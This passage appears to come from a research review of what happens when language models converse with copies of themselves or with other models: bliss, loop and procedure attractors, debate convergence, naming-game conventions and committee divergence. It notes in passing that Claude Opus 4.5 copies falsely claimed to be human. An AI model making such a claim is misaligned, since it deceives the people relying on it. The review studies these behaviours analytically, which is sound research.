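In February 2026, researchers tried the same kind of experiment on models from many developers. Each model talked to itself for 30 turns, starting from each of five prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." Apart from the prompt, the models were supposed to have only the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant".

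Copies of GPT-5.2 built systems when left to talk. In one conversation, they refined a "Growth Contract", a template for planning a career, to version 3 and then 3.1. Each asked the other for its job and constraints, and one replied that it couldn't answer because it had no job. The other eventually chose engineering for it and listed projects with target metrics.

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing instead, the conversation began normally, with questions about styles and skill levels. It then moved to how gyms grade their routes and to scripts for settling arguments about grades. By the end, the copies were repeatedly sending each other "Grades are local." and "Different gym, different scale." So the habit of turning the topic into a procedure did not come from the prompt.

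Other models had their own signatures:

| Model | What its conversations tended toward |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Frameworks, protocols and numbered versions of documents |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Inflated near-nonsense, such as "HYPERBIGBANG, GOD-BRO!" |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Scrutiny of its own honesty, then farewells and empty messages |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | No single pattern, though some conversations looped on goodbyes |

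Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. In one conversation, a copy described itself as a tool most useful when pointed at a problem, and the other called this a deflection. After several turns of such criticism, they agreed that the conversation had reached its natural end and exchanged blank messages. One then said the silence was just the same loop in its final form.

A reader who checked the published transcripts noticed that both copies of Opus 4.5 in these runs seemed to know immediately that they were two AI systems, which the standard instruction wouldn't have told them. The reader suspected that the researchers had used a different system prompt, which was in their code but was supposed to be switched off. The suspicion has some support, because when one of the researchers later showed Opus 4.5 a finished conversation and asked about it, the model replied that the setup had described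 a conversation between two AI instances. That reply may be unreliable, since models can be wrong about such things and this one also claimed to be human in the same reply.

The detail matters because a model that knows it is talking to another AI has an obvious first topic. Anthropic's models also seem to have known. Their published opening messages already greet another AI, but the quoted instruction to act freely doesn't mention one, so the models must have learned about their partner from something else in the setup. Some of the talk about consciousness may therefore be a response to that information.

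The catalogue also rests on few runs. A model that reaches some pattern in only 55% of its conversations would still show it in all five runs about 5% of the time. Further runs by readers support at least the general finding. One reader ran about 30 conversations between copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and most ended in repeated bullet points about some subject, often a technology and AI.

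Another reader measured repetition by compressing the transcript files, since repetitive text shrinks more. The file for Trinity Large, an open-weight model, shrank by a factor of 57 and the file for Llama-3.3-70B by a factor of 34, while the files for GPT-5.2 and the recent Claude models shrank by factors of about 10 to 12. This agrees with the impression that some open-weight models repeated themselves word for word while the others kept varying their language. But each file holds several conversations, so a model's file also shrinks more if the model opens every conversation the same way, even if it never falls into a loop.

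### Would other openings lead to the same place?

Anthropic's results leave little doubt that the patterns recur. Random sampling made every conversation different, yet in three of the four models with published shares, more than half of the conversations reached the same kind of ending. But the 200 openings were all versions of one sentence, so the results are weaker evidence that conversations with very different openings would end the same way.

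Some of the behavior changes with the opening. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes a weekend of informal tests in which pairs of Claude models started from "Hello there" and either argued about which of them was the real Claude or worked out that they were in a test setup and began greeting the human operator. Ko and Geiping vary the opening more systematically, using debates on 20 controversial topics and tracing them through embeddings.

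Thirty turns is also a short time for identifying a final state. Anthropic ran a longer test with a different setup, in which a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi". The model commented on the repetition for about seven turns. It then moved on to fun facts or serial stories, one of them about eleven animals in a land called "Hi-topia", and kept building on them for 50 to 100 turns. Its replies eventually shrank to one or two emojis or a "hi", a change that a 30-turn test would have missed.

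This test ended in a way that resembles the emoji exchanges between copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although it had no second copy to amplify the model's behavior. A partner that adds nothing new may be enough to produce this kind of ending. Researchers could use the test as a control for self-conversations if they ran it on the same models for the same number of turns.

Stopping at a fixed turn can also make a chance event look like the state a conversation settles into. In one of the Opus 4.5 conversations, a copy claimed near the turn limit that it had been a human facilitator all along. The other copy accepted this and asked a question, and the run ended there. The researchers saw such a claim only once, so it was more likely a passing error than a state these conversations tend to reach.

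The fixed length also prevents the models from ending the conversation early. When Anthropic gave copies of Opus 4 that option, they used it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had typically not reached the spiritual phase. Bliss in the open-ended conversations therefore depended on the experimenter keeping the exchange going after the models would have stopped.

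None of these experiments interrupts a settled conversation to find out whether it returns to the same state. Kaplanski did insert foreign text into conversations, but his model played a user and an assistant, and he tracked general clusters rather than a known end state such as bliss. An experimenter could let two copies of Opus 4.1 reach bliss, replace one message with a question about bus timetables, and continue for another 50 turns. New conversations that begin with the same question would serve as the control. If the interrupted conversations return to bliss and the new ones don't reach it, the earlier text is causing the return. If both reach bliss equally often, the model gets there even from a question about bus timetables, and the basin is much wider than experiments with open-ended prompts could show.

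## Why do self-conversations end where they do?

Nobody has isolated the cause, but a combination of explanations fits the evidence better than any single one. Training gives each model its own habits, and when two copies have no task and no way to end the conversation, those habits grow stronger as the copies respond to each other. It is less clear why copies of Claude Opus 4 fell quiet at the end instead of becoming more and more ecstatic.

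The table lists the main explanations and what we would expect to see if each were right.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what it received | The change is gradual, and its direction depends on the model's habits |
| The assistant is a thinly described character, so the model fills in the gaps | Copies turn to AI and the self, and giving them a fuller role changes the ending |
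| Training for warmth leaves neither copy with a reason to object | A critical partner prevents the end state |
| The conversation has no task and cannot end | A task or an exit prevents the end state |
| Unfamiliar input pushes the model back toward base-model behavior | The endings resemble a base model's text |

### A small bias that grows

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares Claude's self-conversations to repeated image generation. Gene Kogan gave ChatGPT a photograph and asked it hundreds of times to generate the same scene five seconds later. The people gradually became caricatures of Black people, and everything else disappeared. Alexander suspects a bias toward diversity that is too slight to notice in one picture but accumulates over hundreds. He thinks Claude has a similarly slight bias toward talking about consciousness and bliss,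 which doesn't affect an answer about flatworm genetics but adds up when two copies talk without a set subject.

The linear model of return can also show how a small bias grows. Suppose each message has a score for spiritual content from 0 to 100, equal to *a* times the previous message's score plus 1 point for the language model's bias.

| Message | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.95 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.05 |
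|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 20 | 33.1 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 15.7 | 30 | 66.4 |
| Eventually | 2 | 20 | 100, at message 100 | 100, at message 37 |

The first message scores 1 in every column, so the bias would be hard to see in a single answer. A person who keeps returning to their own subject keeps *a* small, and the score stays near 2. A second copy of the model that continues whatever it receives raises *a* close to or above 1.

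If *a* is above 1, the conversation amplifies whatever it contains, including hostility. If negative scores stood for hostile messages, a conversation at *a* = 1.05 that started below −20 would become more and more hostile. Claude's conversations don't seem to work this way. According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with Kyle Fish, who set up Anthropic's experiments, the bliss state appeared even in exchanges that began adversarially. So something must also favor warmth in particular.

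Alexander argues that a model asked to show certain traits plays the sort of character who would have them, including that character's other traits. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the result was "kind of a hippie". This is plausible, but he came up with it after seeing the result. The same four traits could also describe other characters, such as a good nurse, who would not be expected to end a long conversation in Sanskrit.

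The direction a self-conversation takes depends on the model. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, seven models received the same open-ended prompt, and four reached what the paper counts as bliss. Grok 4.3 instead followed an invented lawsuit through hearings, appeals and sanctions, and message after message began "Let's stay inside the flood docket". GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth about a "First Weaver" and then explained how to turn it into a PDF. From turn 20 onward, the model's identity accounted for 72% of the variance along the main dimension that separated bliss from the other endings. This counts against the paper's conclusion that the bliss attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue and not the characteristics of a particular model.

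Ko and Geiping found that different models' self-conversations started in the same region of embedding space and moved apart over the following turns. This also happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", so the debate roles in their main experiment did not create the pattern. We would expect this gradual separation if small habits accumulate. The evidence for it is in their plots rather than their numerical score for separation. They treat a score above 1 as a sign that a model's endpoints are separate from those of its nearest neighbor, but the distance they use includes the spread within both groups, so even two identical groups would score 2.

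An attempt to suppress GPT-5.2's habit of turning everything into procedures also fits the idea of accumulation. The researchers who had found the habit gave the model nine rules, including bans on designing frameworks, numbering versions and writing code, and told it to talk like a person. The copies began with a normal exchange about being busy but not satisfied. By turn 22, they were building a branching decision procedure in which one copy had to reply with two words to receive a "ten-minute move". By the end, they were setting rules for how to write a paragraph. When the researchers also gave the copies climbing as a topic, all three runs stayed on climbing, but the copies spent the late turns diagnosing chains of mechanical failure in a climber's grip and footwork.

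In the calculation, cutting the bias from 1 point to 0.2 at *a* = 1.05 delays the arrival at 100 from message 37 to message 67. A rule that weakens a habit without removing it would therefore delay the end state, and the end state was delayed. The rules might also have lost their influence as the transcript grew. Repeating them before every turn would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why do the copies fall silent?

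Clara Collier raised an objection to this explanation in Asterisk's interview with Fish and Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher. If each copy exaggerates what it receives, the conversation should keep getting more manic, but in long runs it winds down. Bowman described a progression from mania to peace to near emptiness, with many blank turns and then perhaps a single candle emoji. Fish added that if amplification were the whole explanation, the philosophy should also keep getting deeper, but the conversations pass through distinct phases. He was surprised that one direction dominated so completely and could only suggest that the tendency in that direction was slightly stronger than the others.

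The copies may amplify something other than excitement. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* proposes four candidates: simplicity, reference to the conversation itself, confidence, and the difficulty of contradicting what has been said. "Everything is one" scores high on at least three of them, and silence is the simplest possible message. But with four candidates, almost any ending maximizes at least one of them. Researchers can test these explanations only if they pick one in advance and measure it, for example by counting the hedging words in each message. Confidence already looks doubtful as a general explanation, because Claude Mythos Preview's conversations were mostly about uncertainty.

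Another account starts from the training objective, which is to predict text accurately. As two copies come to resemble each other, each message makes the next more predictable, until there is nothing left to add. On this view, conversations naturally end in silence, and they pass through spiritual language first because texts about unity and eternity share many words with texts about coherence. If this is right, entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, should fall steadily from turn to turn, and embeddings of spiritual words should lie unusually close to those of words such as "harmony" and "completeness".

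No published study seems to have tested either prediction on these conversations. To test them, outside researchers would need the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. These are easier to get for open-weight models such as Qwen3 235B, whose self-conversations also reached the bliss state.

The argument has a gap, because training rewards a model for predicting text well, not for making text predictable. A good predictor of coin tosses gives heads and tails a 50% chance each, and nothing in its training pushes it to make the coin land on heads. Falling entropy would also be weak support for the argument, because entropy falls in any loop that repeats itself. Wang and colleagues found that perplexity, a closely related measure, also fell in paraphrase loops that had nothing to do with spirituality. A better test would be whether entropy falls well before the copies begin to repeat each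 other.

### A character with gaps

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *the void* (2025) that developers never properly defined the assistant. In a comment on the essay, he writes that its most noticeable qualities were either chosen by people early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or arose as models filled in details that nobody had specified. According to Asterisk's summary, models draw these details from human text in general, from post-training, and from their own inferences about what such a character should be like.

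A reader of the essay compares this to writing dialogue for an alien called a xyzzy. The writer may know a lot about the alien's planet and evolution but not how it would answer a question about its favorite video games, so the writer makes up an answer and builds on it. Two copies of GPT-5.2 did almost exactly this when one needed a job to complete a career plan and the other picked engineering.

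Conversations between copies of a model may turn to consciousness so often because the copies, with no user to help, have little to discuss except themselves, and people have written a great deal about whether machines have minds. A second copy may not be necessary. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models from several families described subjective experience after prompts that kept a single model attending to its own processing. These descriptions were more alike than those from the control conditions. But the prompts in that study set the subject, whereas the copies of Opus 4 arrived at it on their own.

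If so, a fuller role should change the ending, and it partly did. The researchers who tested GPT-5.2 also asked one copy of a model to play a human user. With Grok, the "user" was bored at work and wanted help with a spreadsheet. Several turns later, the copies were writing in capitals about fantasy football, a video game boss and beer. With Claude, the "user" kept saying goodbye in new ways, exchanged heart emojis with the assistant and finally narrated closing the laptop. Ordinary human subjects replaced talk of AI's inner life, but the conversations still escalated or got stuck in farewells. Gaps in the character may therefore affect what the copies talk about more than how the conversation develops.

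Some replies to *the void* dispute how much writing about AI can shape the assistant. One gives a toy example in which more discussion of AI risk in the pretraining text might shift the odds between a good and a bad persona by two bits, or a factor of four, but post-training has a far stronger influence and decides the outcome. The counterargument is that many characters would behave equally well during post-training, so it can't select between them. This seems especially relevant to self-conversations, because if developers rarely train on the thirtieth turn of a conversation between two assistants, post-training puts little direct pressure on what happens there.

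### Nothing to do and no way out

Bowman says that copies that discuss a subject reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion, and then move into bliss. A conversation usually ends with thanks, but here the program requires another message, and a model trained to be warm answers thanks with more thanks. Bowman attributes the rest to fine-tuning that steers conversations in a "warm, curious, open-hearted direction", with that steering repeated 50 times.

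When Anthropic let copies of Opus 4 leave conversations with each other, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. In a separate test, the model could also leave conversations with 850 simulated users. It was most likely to leave early when users asked for harmful or sexual content or help with violating privacy, and least likely when they wanted help with code, legal questions or explanations. So the model didn't leave every conversation as soon as it could, and useful work seemed to make it stay.

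*Worldviews in Large Language Models* reports the best test of whether a task matters. Eight conversations between copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash used the same prompt, which said that both participants were AI agents with complete freedom. All five that opened with "Hello!" reached bliss, while none of the three that opened with an arithmetic problem did. If the opening made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 56. The result also shows that telling two copies that they are both AI agents is not enough to produce bliss, at least in this model.

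Having a task doesn't always prevent the bliss state, since Opus 4 also entered it in some of Anthropic's audits. But the model may have finished the task first. In the audit that began with a criminal network, it wrote halfway through that "we've fulfilled its purpose", and spiritual language became dominant later. Researchers could mark the turn at which each audit's task seems complete and check whether the bliss state usually follows.

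The models' inability to leave the conversation explains why endings repeat better than it explains what they contain. Copies of Olmo 3.1 said goodbye by wishing each other a calm harbor, kind tides and guiding stars, then did so again in slightly different words. Repetitive endings can also occur without warmth. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that criticized each other also ended in farewells and blank messages. Their criticism may have kept them from reaching a state of bliss, but it didn't give them anything else to do.

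### What Olmo's training stages show

In most of post-training, one side of the conversation is a user with a request, so a conversation between two assistants is unfamiliar input. This might push a model back toward base model behavior, including the tendency to repeat itself. The study that included the GPT-5.2 experiments investigated this by running the same kind of conversation on copies of Olmo saved at different points in training, generally with five runs per copy.

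| Point in training | What the conversations looked like |
|---|---|
| Early supervised fine-tuning | Identical lists of safety policies, with growing chains of postscripts such as "P.P.P.P.S. I'm ready whenever you are!" |
| Late supervised fine-tuning | Exact two-turn loops of polite assistant phrases in every run |
| Preference training (DPO) | Varied material, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story that kept advancing |
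| Early reinforcement learning | Detailed discussions of physics, gene editing and glowing squid |
| Late reinforcement learning | Quiet "zen" exchanges in four of five runs, such as "Just being. Together." |
| Released model | Quiet exchanges in two of five runs, while another was still making progress on the Fermi paradox |

The results don't fit a simple return to base-model behavior. The repeated text is mostly offers to help and safety policies, which are typical of an assistant rather than of the web pages a base model imitates. The zen exchanges were most common late in training, when the model had moved furthest from its base version. The repetition itself could still come from pretraining, because the copying mechanism behind ordinary loops works on any text, including an assistant's polite phrases. Running the base model from the same openings would give a direct comparison.

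These results also count against the idea that training for agreeable answers causes convergence. If it did, preference training should have made the loops worse, but the conversations became more varied after it. By contrast, Karouzos and colleagues found that preference training with DPO made a related Olmo model's answers to the same prompt more alike, so a model can apparently give less varied answers to one request and still have more varied conversations with itself.

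With only five runs, the drop from four zen runs to two could easily be chance. The change from loops in every run to varied stories and tutorials is harder to dismiss. Each stage changed both the training data and the method, so the table can't show which mattered.

### Does an end state reveal a preference?

What people do when they are free to do anything is usually some evidence of what they want, and *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* applies this reasoning to Claude. On this view, models normally satisfy their preferences by helping users, and when there is no user, bliss may be the best remaining option. Opus 4's comments seem to support this. After Anthropic showed it transcripts and explained the setup, it described the conversations as positive, joyous states, if it has experiences at all, and concluded that they should continue. One reply to the post takes these comments as close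 to proof that the model prefers bliss.

The post's author answers that Claude could call a state joyous without steering toward it, and would probably describe many other conversations the same way. Anthropic's data from real users give this some support. The company screened 250,000 conversations with an early version of Opus 4 and found 1,787 with signs of extreme happiness, whose causes included fixing technical problems and writing fiction as well as discussing consciousness. The author also doubts that bliss would rank first among Claude's preferences. If the copies were pursuing what they most prefer, they might instead write something like a guide to building a cheap water filter for disaster areas.

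A series of small habits can produce an outcome that nobody chose. Two people may stand at a door for a long time, each insisting out of real politeness that the other go first, although neither wants to be there. Copies of Claude that answer thanks with thanks could reach bliss in the same way. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* also considers that bliss may be a breakdown that occurs when identical copies confuse their identities or meet questions about consciousness that they can't resolve.

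Fish acknowledges that the early exits count against a strong preference for bliss. He says the models may not want to reach that state and may do so only because the conversation has to continue. He also points out that most people don't pursue transcendent states even when they have heard of them. But an early exit doesn't show that the model dislikes bliss, because ending a conversation once it seems complete may be a trained habit too, and a model that leaves at turn seven hasn't been through the later turns.

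A better test would give the model a choice between known outcomes. At turn seven, an experimenter could show each copy how earlier conversations ended and let it choose whether to continue, stop or switch to a useful task, with the options in random order. If the copies regularly chose to continue, even when that meant giving up a task they otherwise favor, that would be evidence that they prefer the end state. It would not show that the model feels anything, and Anthropic urges extreme caution in interpreting its welfare findings.

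## What happens when different models talk to one another?

When two different models talk to each other, they usually end up more alike than when each talks to itself, though one often changes more than the other. In larger groups, models can settle on a shared word. Researchers have come closer to measuring attractors in the strict sense in these groups than in any conversation, because the group's state is small enough to write down.

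### Does each model have its own endpoint?

Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon Go, for 20 turns each. One participant received arguments in favor and the other arguments against, and every debate on a topic began with the same neutral message. In some debates a model talked to itself, and in others it talked to a different model. They turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that they could compare replies across topics. They call the last reply the endpoint.

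The self-conversations supply the reference points. For each model, a separation score divides the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of its nearest neighbor by the spread of its own endpoints. The scores run from 1.50 to 4.08. All exceed the researchers' threshold of 1, but so would any score, since it equals

1 + (neighbor's spread + squared distance between the two centers) / own spread

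The last column of this table follows from their figures.

| Model | Score | Own spread | Squared distance between centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (10 turns only) | 1.84 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
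| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.50 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Gemini has by far the highest score because its endpoints vary so little, not because it ends far from its neighbor. Still, the models end in different places on average. If two models had the same tendencies, the centers of their 20 endpoints would differ by only 0.01 to 0.03 by chance. Each distance in the table is at least about five times the chance value for its pair.

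An attractor should also bring debates on different topics closer together. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics fell by 40% for Gemini, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen, but grew by at least 31% for the other five models. Ko and Geiping also report that endpoints group weakly by model and not at all by topic, but they had already subtracted each topic's average, which removed most of the differences that could have grouped endpoints by topic.

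### Destination or writing style?

Embeddings capture style as well as content, so a model that wrote in the same recognizable style from its first reply would have its own endpoint region even if nothing developed during the conversation. To rule this out, we would need to compare how far apart the models' embeddings are at the end with how far apart they are in the first replies.

The trajectories in Ko and Geiping's plots separate gradually, which is evidence against a constant style, but they give no number for the first replies. The spread they list for turn 1 is identical to four decimal places for six of the eight models, so turn 1 seems to be the shared opening message, which would make all the trajectories start together by design.

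Their other checks don't settle the question. Selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds, and a second embedding program gave broadly the same results. A constant writing style would produce both findings, as well as the one from the check with neutral roles.

Better evidence comes from a judging model that classified each reply by the move it made. Meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself) made up 7% of Claude Haiku's moves in the first three turns and 48% in the last three. The other five models in that comparison all started at 4% or less and ended at 15% or less. For GPT-4o mini, pleasantries with no argument rose from 2% to 51% of moves. Differences this large must have developed during the debates. An experimenter could test the embeddings directly by having one model rewrite all the endpoints in a uniform style and then measuring the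 separation again.

### Who moves toward whom?

Ko and Geiping pair different models and measure how far each one ends from its usual endpoint, which is where it ends when it talks to itself. Suppose that on some topic model A usually ends at (0, 0) and model B at (10, 0), but when they debate each other, A ends at (4, 3) and B at (8, 0).

The pull on A is how far it moved toward B's endpoint, divided by the whole distance to that endpoint. A moved by (4, 3) and the line to B is (10, 0), so the pull is (4 × 10 + 3 × 0)/10², or 0.4. A also moved 3 units sideways, which gives an off-axis drift of 3/10, or 0.3. The pull on B is 0.2, so A moved more toward B than B did toward A. The distance between the two models shrank from 10 to 5, a contraction of 50%.

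In the real debates, the mean contraction over 17 pairings was 23.6%. It ranged from −1.3% for Grok and Gemini, which ended no closer than before, to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The average pull was lowest for Claude Haiku, at 0.266, and highest for GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.665. Haiku moved less than each of its five partners, though the difference from Qwen could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 nano was paired only with GPT-4o mini, so its average may not hold with other partners.

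Contraction can occur without either model adopting the other's habits. The last two replies in a mixed debate respond to each other, while the reference endpoints come from two separate conversations. Two replies about the same proposal for phone lockers, for example, will be similar whoever wrote them. A fairer measure would compare model A's last reply in one mixed debate with model B's last reply in another debate between the same models on the same topic.

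The pull can arise from chance variation in the reference endpoint alone. Suppose A usually ends near (0, 0), but on this topic its self-conversation happened to end at (0, 5) and B's at (5, 0). If A then debates B and ends at its usual (0, 0), it seems to have moved by (0, −5). The vector from A's reference endpoint to B's is (5, −5), so the pull is 25/50, or 0.5, even though B had no influence.

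This error is largest for models whose endpoints vary a lot, so it could explain part of the high pull on GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron. It can't easily explain why the pull on Haiku is about half the pull on Gemini (0.266 against 0.540), because Haiku's endpoints vary more than four times as much as Gemini's. Haiku's resistance is therefore one of the firmer results.

Ko and Geiping calculated a baseline for off-axis drift by substituting endpoints from the same model's debates on other topics. The observed drift averaged 0.817, compared with 0.752 for the baseline. Most of the off-axis drift is therefore ordinary variation between debates, not new behavior that appears only when two models meet.

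### Habits spread, but opinions don't always converge

Trait measurements avoid some of these difficulties because they compare how a model behaves with a given partner to how it behaves with a copy of itself. Partners of Claude Haiku increased their meta-commentary by 15 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest effect on flattery, raising its partners' scores by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

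In a debate between these two models about banning cell phones, Haiku asked whether they had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini called this a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyze the conversation too. When Gemini debated school uniforms with GPT-4o mini, they ended up praising each other's commitment in nearly identical messages.

After every turn, each model rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed with statements about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral answers regardless of their assigned side. Some GPT models that argued against a proposal came to support it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. When the models had no assigned sides, their ratings settled at different levels, with Grok's higher than Claude Haiku's.

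Meanwhile the tone became friendlier. Across all conversations, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. From tone alone, the debaters would have seemed to be reaching agreement.

None of these debates includes a disturbance after the conversation has settled, so they can't show whether it would return to the same pattern. A follow-up could easily replace Haiku with a second copy of Gemini at turn 20 and continue for another 20 turns. If the meta-commentary faded, Gemini would have returned to its own habits. If it continued, the transcript alone would be enough to sustain Haiku's habit.

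### Groups that agree on a word

In a naming game, players meet in random pairs and each picks a name from a list. They score points if the names match and lose points otherwise. Human players usually end up all choosing the same name, even though nobody sees the whole group.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran this game with groups of 24 copies of a model and a list of ten letters. Each copy's prompt contained its last five encounters and didn't mention a group. For all four models they tested, the copies agreed on a letter, and for three of the models this happened within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

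The copies settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual copies had no initial preference. The researchers traced this bias in Llama 3.1 using a choice between Q and M. In their first encounter, copies chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from an even split. After a match they nearly always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched to their partner's, so the second choice was still balanced, with M at 48.7%.

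The bias appeared in the third choice. A copy that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 84.8% of cases, while a copy that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45.1%. Averaged over the likely histories, M's share rose to 56.3%. Copies then met M more often, which made M more successful and led still more copies to adopt it.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned about this game from their training data. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that memorized knowledge doesn't fully account for the results, partly because the strength and direction of the bias differ between models. Ashery and colleagues had used reworded prompts and random six-character strings as names, and still found biased agreement.

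Leakage matters more for the claim that the conventions arise spontaneously than for whether they are attractors, because a rule learned from textbooks can still lead a group toward one state.

### How many dissenters does it take?

Ashery and colleagues tested how stable a convention is by starting groups in full agreement on one letter and adding committed members who always played the other. Everyone switched if the number of committed members was above a critical level; otherwise the group stayed in a mixed state. The critical share ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one member in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 (16 members out of 24). The share was higher when the group had started on the letter that usually won. For most of the models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might succeed with more time. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold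 was about 25%.

Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even when no members were committed to a different one. Agreement on the weaker letter seems to be an unstable equilibrium, which lasts only until something disturbs it slightly.

The closest test of whether a group returns to agreement after a disturbance is a run that had one committed dissenter in a group that had agreed on the stronger letter. When left alone, Llama 3.1 groups sometimes strayed from agreement but kept coming back. Llama 3 groups never strayed on their own, yet one dissenter could briefly fill some members' memories with the other letter. A group's stability when left alone is therefore a poor guide to how well it withstands disturbance. The dissenter also stayed active throughout the run, so removing it after a few rounds would test return more cleanly.

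### Calculating the attractors

A naming game is much easier to analyze than a conversation because each member's memory holds only five encounters. With two words to choose from, that allows 1,365 possible memories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded each model's probability of choosing either word for each possible memory. They could then simulate very large groups without running the model again, and they checked that smaller simulations matched games the models actually played.

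For an infinitely large group, they write the change in the share *x*ₖ of members with memory *k* as

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts members who lose memory *k* in a new encounter. The second counts members who acquire it. *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that a member with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting a member with memory *j*. The group is at a fixed point when the two terms balance for every memory, as they do when everyone agrees on one word.

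Flint and colleagues then calculated whether small deviations from each fixed point grow or shrink, which is the mathematical equivalent of pushing the system and seeing whether it returns. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words. For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement on at least one of the two words was stable. For Llama 3.1 and the pair "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, and large groups did remain mixed in the simulations.

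When both words are stable, the starting point determines the outcome, and chance matters less as the group grows. If each member picks a word at random, the share choosing one word typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points in a group of 24, but by only half a point in a group of 10,000. A small group can therefore settle on either word by chance, while a large one follows the average path. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", "African" won in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000.

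Groups can reverse their members' preferences. A single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so testing only single copies would have led to the wrong prediction.

These results are the best match so far for the strict definition, because the fixed points, basins and stability were all calculated from measured behavior. However, they cover only copies of one model that met at random and chose between two words. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) shows that who meets whom affects whether a group agrees. In some networks, large Llama groups that otherwise stayed mixed on "young" and "old" reached agreement when members kept the same neighbors, but no group agreed when the experimenters kept reshuffling the connections.

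### Committees that drift apart

Interaction can also make outcomes less predictable. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five model instances discuss policy questions for 20 rounds and choose one of three options. With greedy decoding on a single machine, repeating a discussion exactly gave identical results. But when the researchers reworded each question in 20 ways that didn't change its meaning, the committees' stated preferences moved apart over the rounds, and their final recommendations often differed.

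They measured the growth by fitting a line to the logarithm of the average distance between runs, a method used to estimate Lyapunov exponents. They ran one health question repeatedly through commercial services at a temperature of 0. Without assigned roles, the slope was 0.0221 per round for five copies of one model and 0.0947 for a committee of different models. At those rates, differences double about every 31 and 7 rounds, respectively. Assigning roles raised the slope for identical models but lowered it for mixed ones. Letting members read only the last three arguments instead of 15 reduced the divergence, which suggests that the accumulated discussion amplifies small differences.

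An earlier title of the paper called these dynamics chaotic, but growing differences over 20 rounds don't establish chaos. Repeatedly squaring 0.99 and 1.01 also drives them apart, because they lie on either side of 1. Two committees could likewise start near the boundary between two basins, drift apart and then each settle on a recommendation. In a chaotic system, they would keep changing unpredictably. Longer discussions could distinguish the two cases, since settled committees would stop changing their positions and the distance between them would stay constant.

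*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) also supports the idea that group discussions settle. It models each participant as having an underlying belief that keeps pulling on its stated opinion, and finds that discussions settle within the range spanned by these beliefs. But the researchers have to infer the beliefs, so the most informative test would be to estimate them in one set of discussions and use them to predict where others end.

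### A social network for agents

The largest collection of models talking to one another is Moltbook, a social network that appeared in 2026 and had more than a million AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the average content of posts soon stabilized, while individual posts remained varied and didn't narrow to a few topics. The stable average is weak evidence of an attractor, because an average over so many posts can hold steady even if every agent keeps changing.

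It is also unclear how much of the content came from agents acting on their own. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an access key could post as a registered agent, and several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Until researchers can separate the effects of human instructions from the agents' own tendencies, Moltbook can't show where a population of models would settle if left alone.

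## Does a chatbot's persona hold, drift or return?

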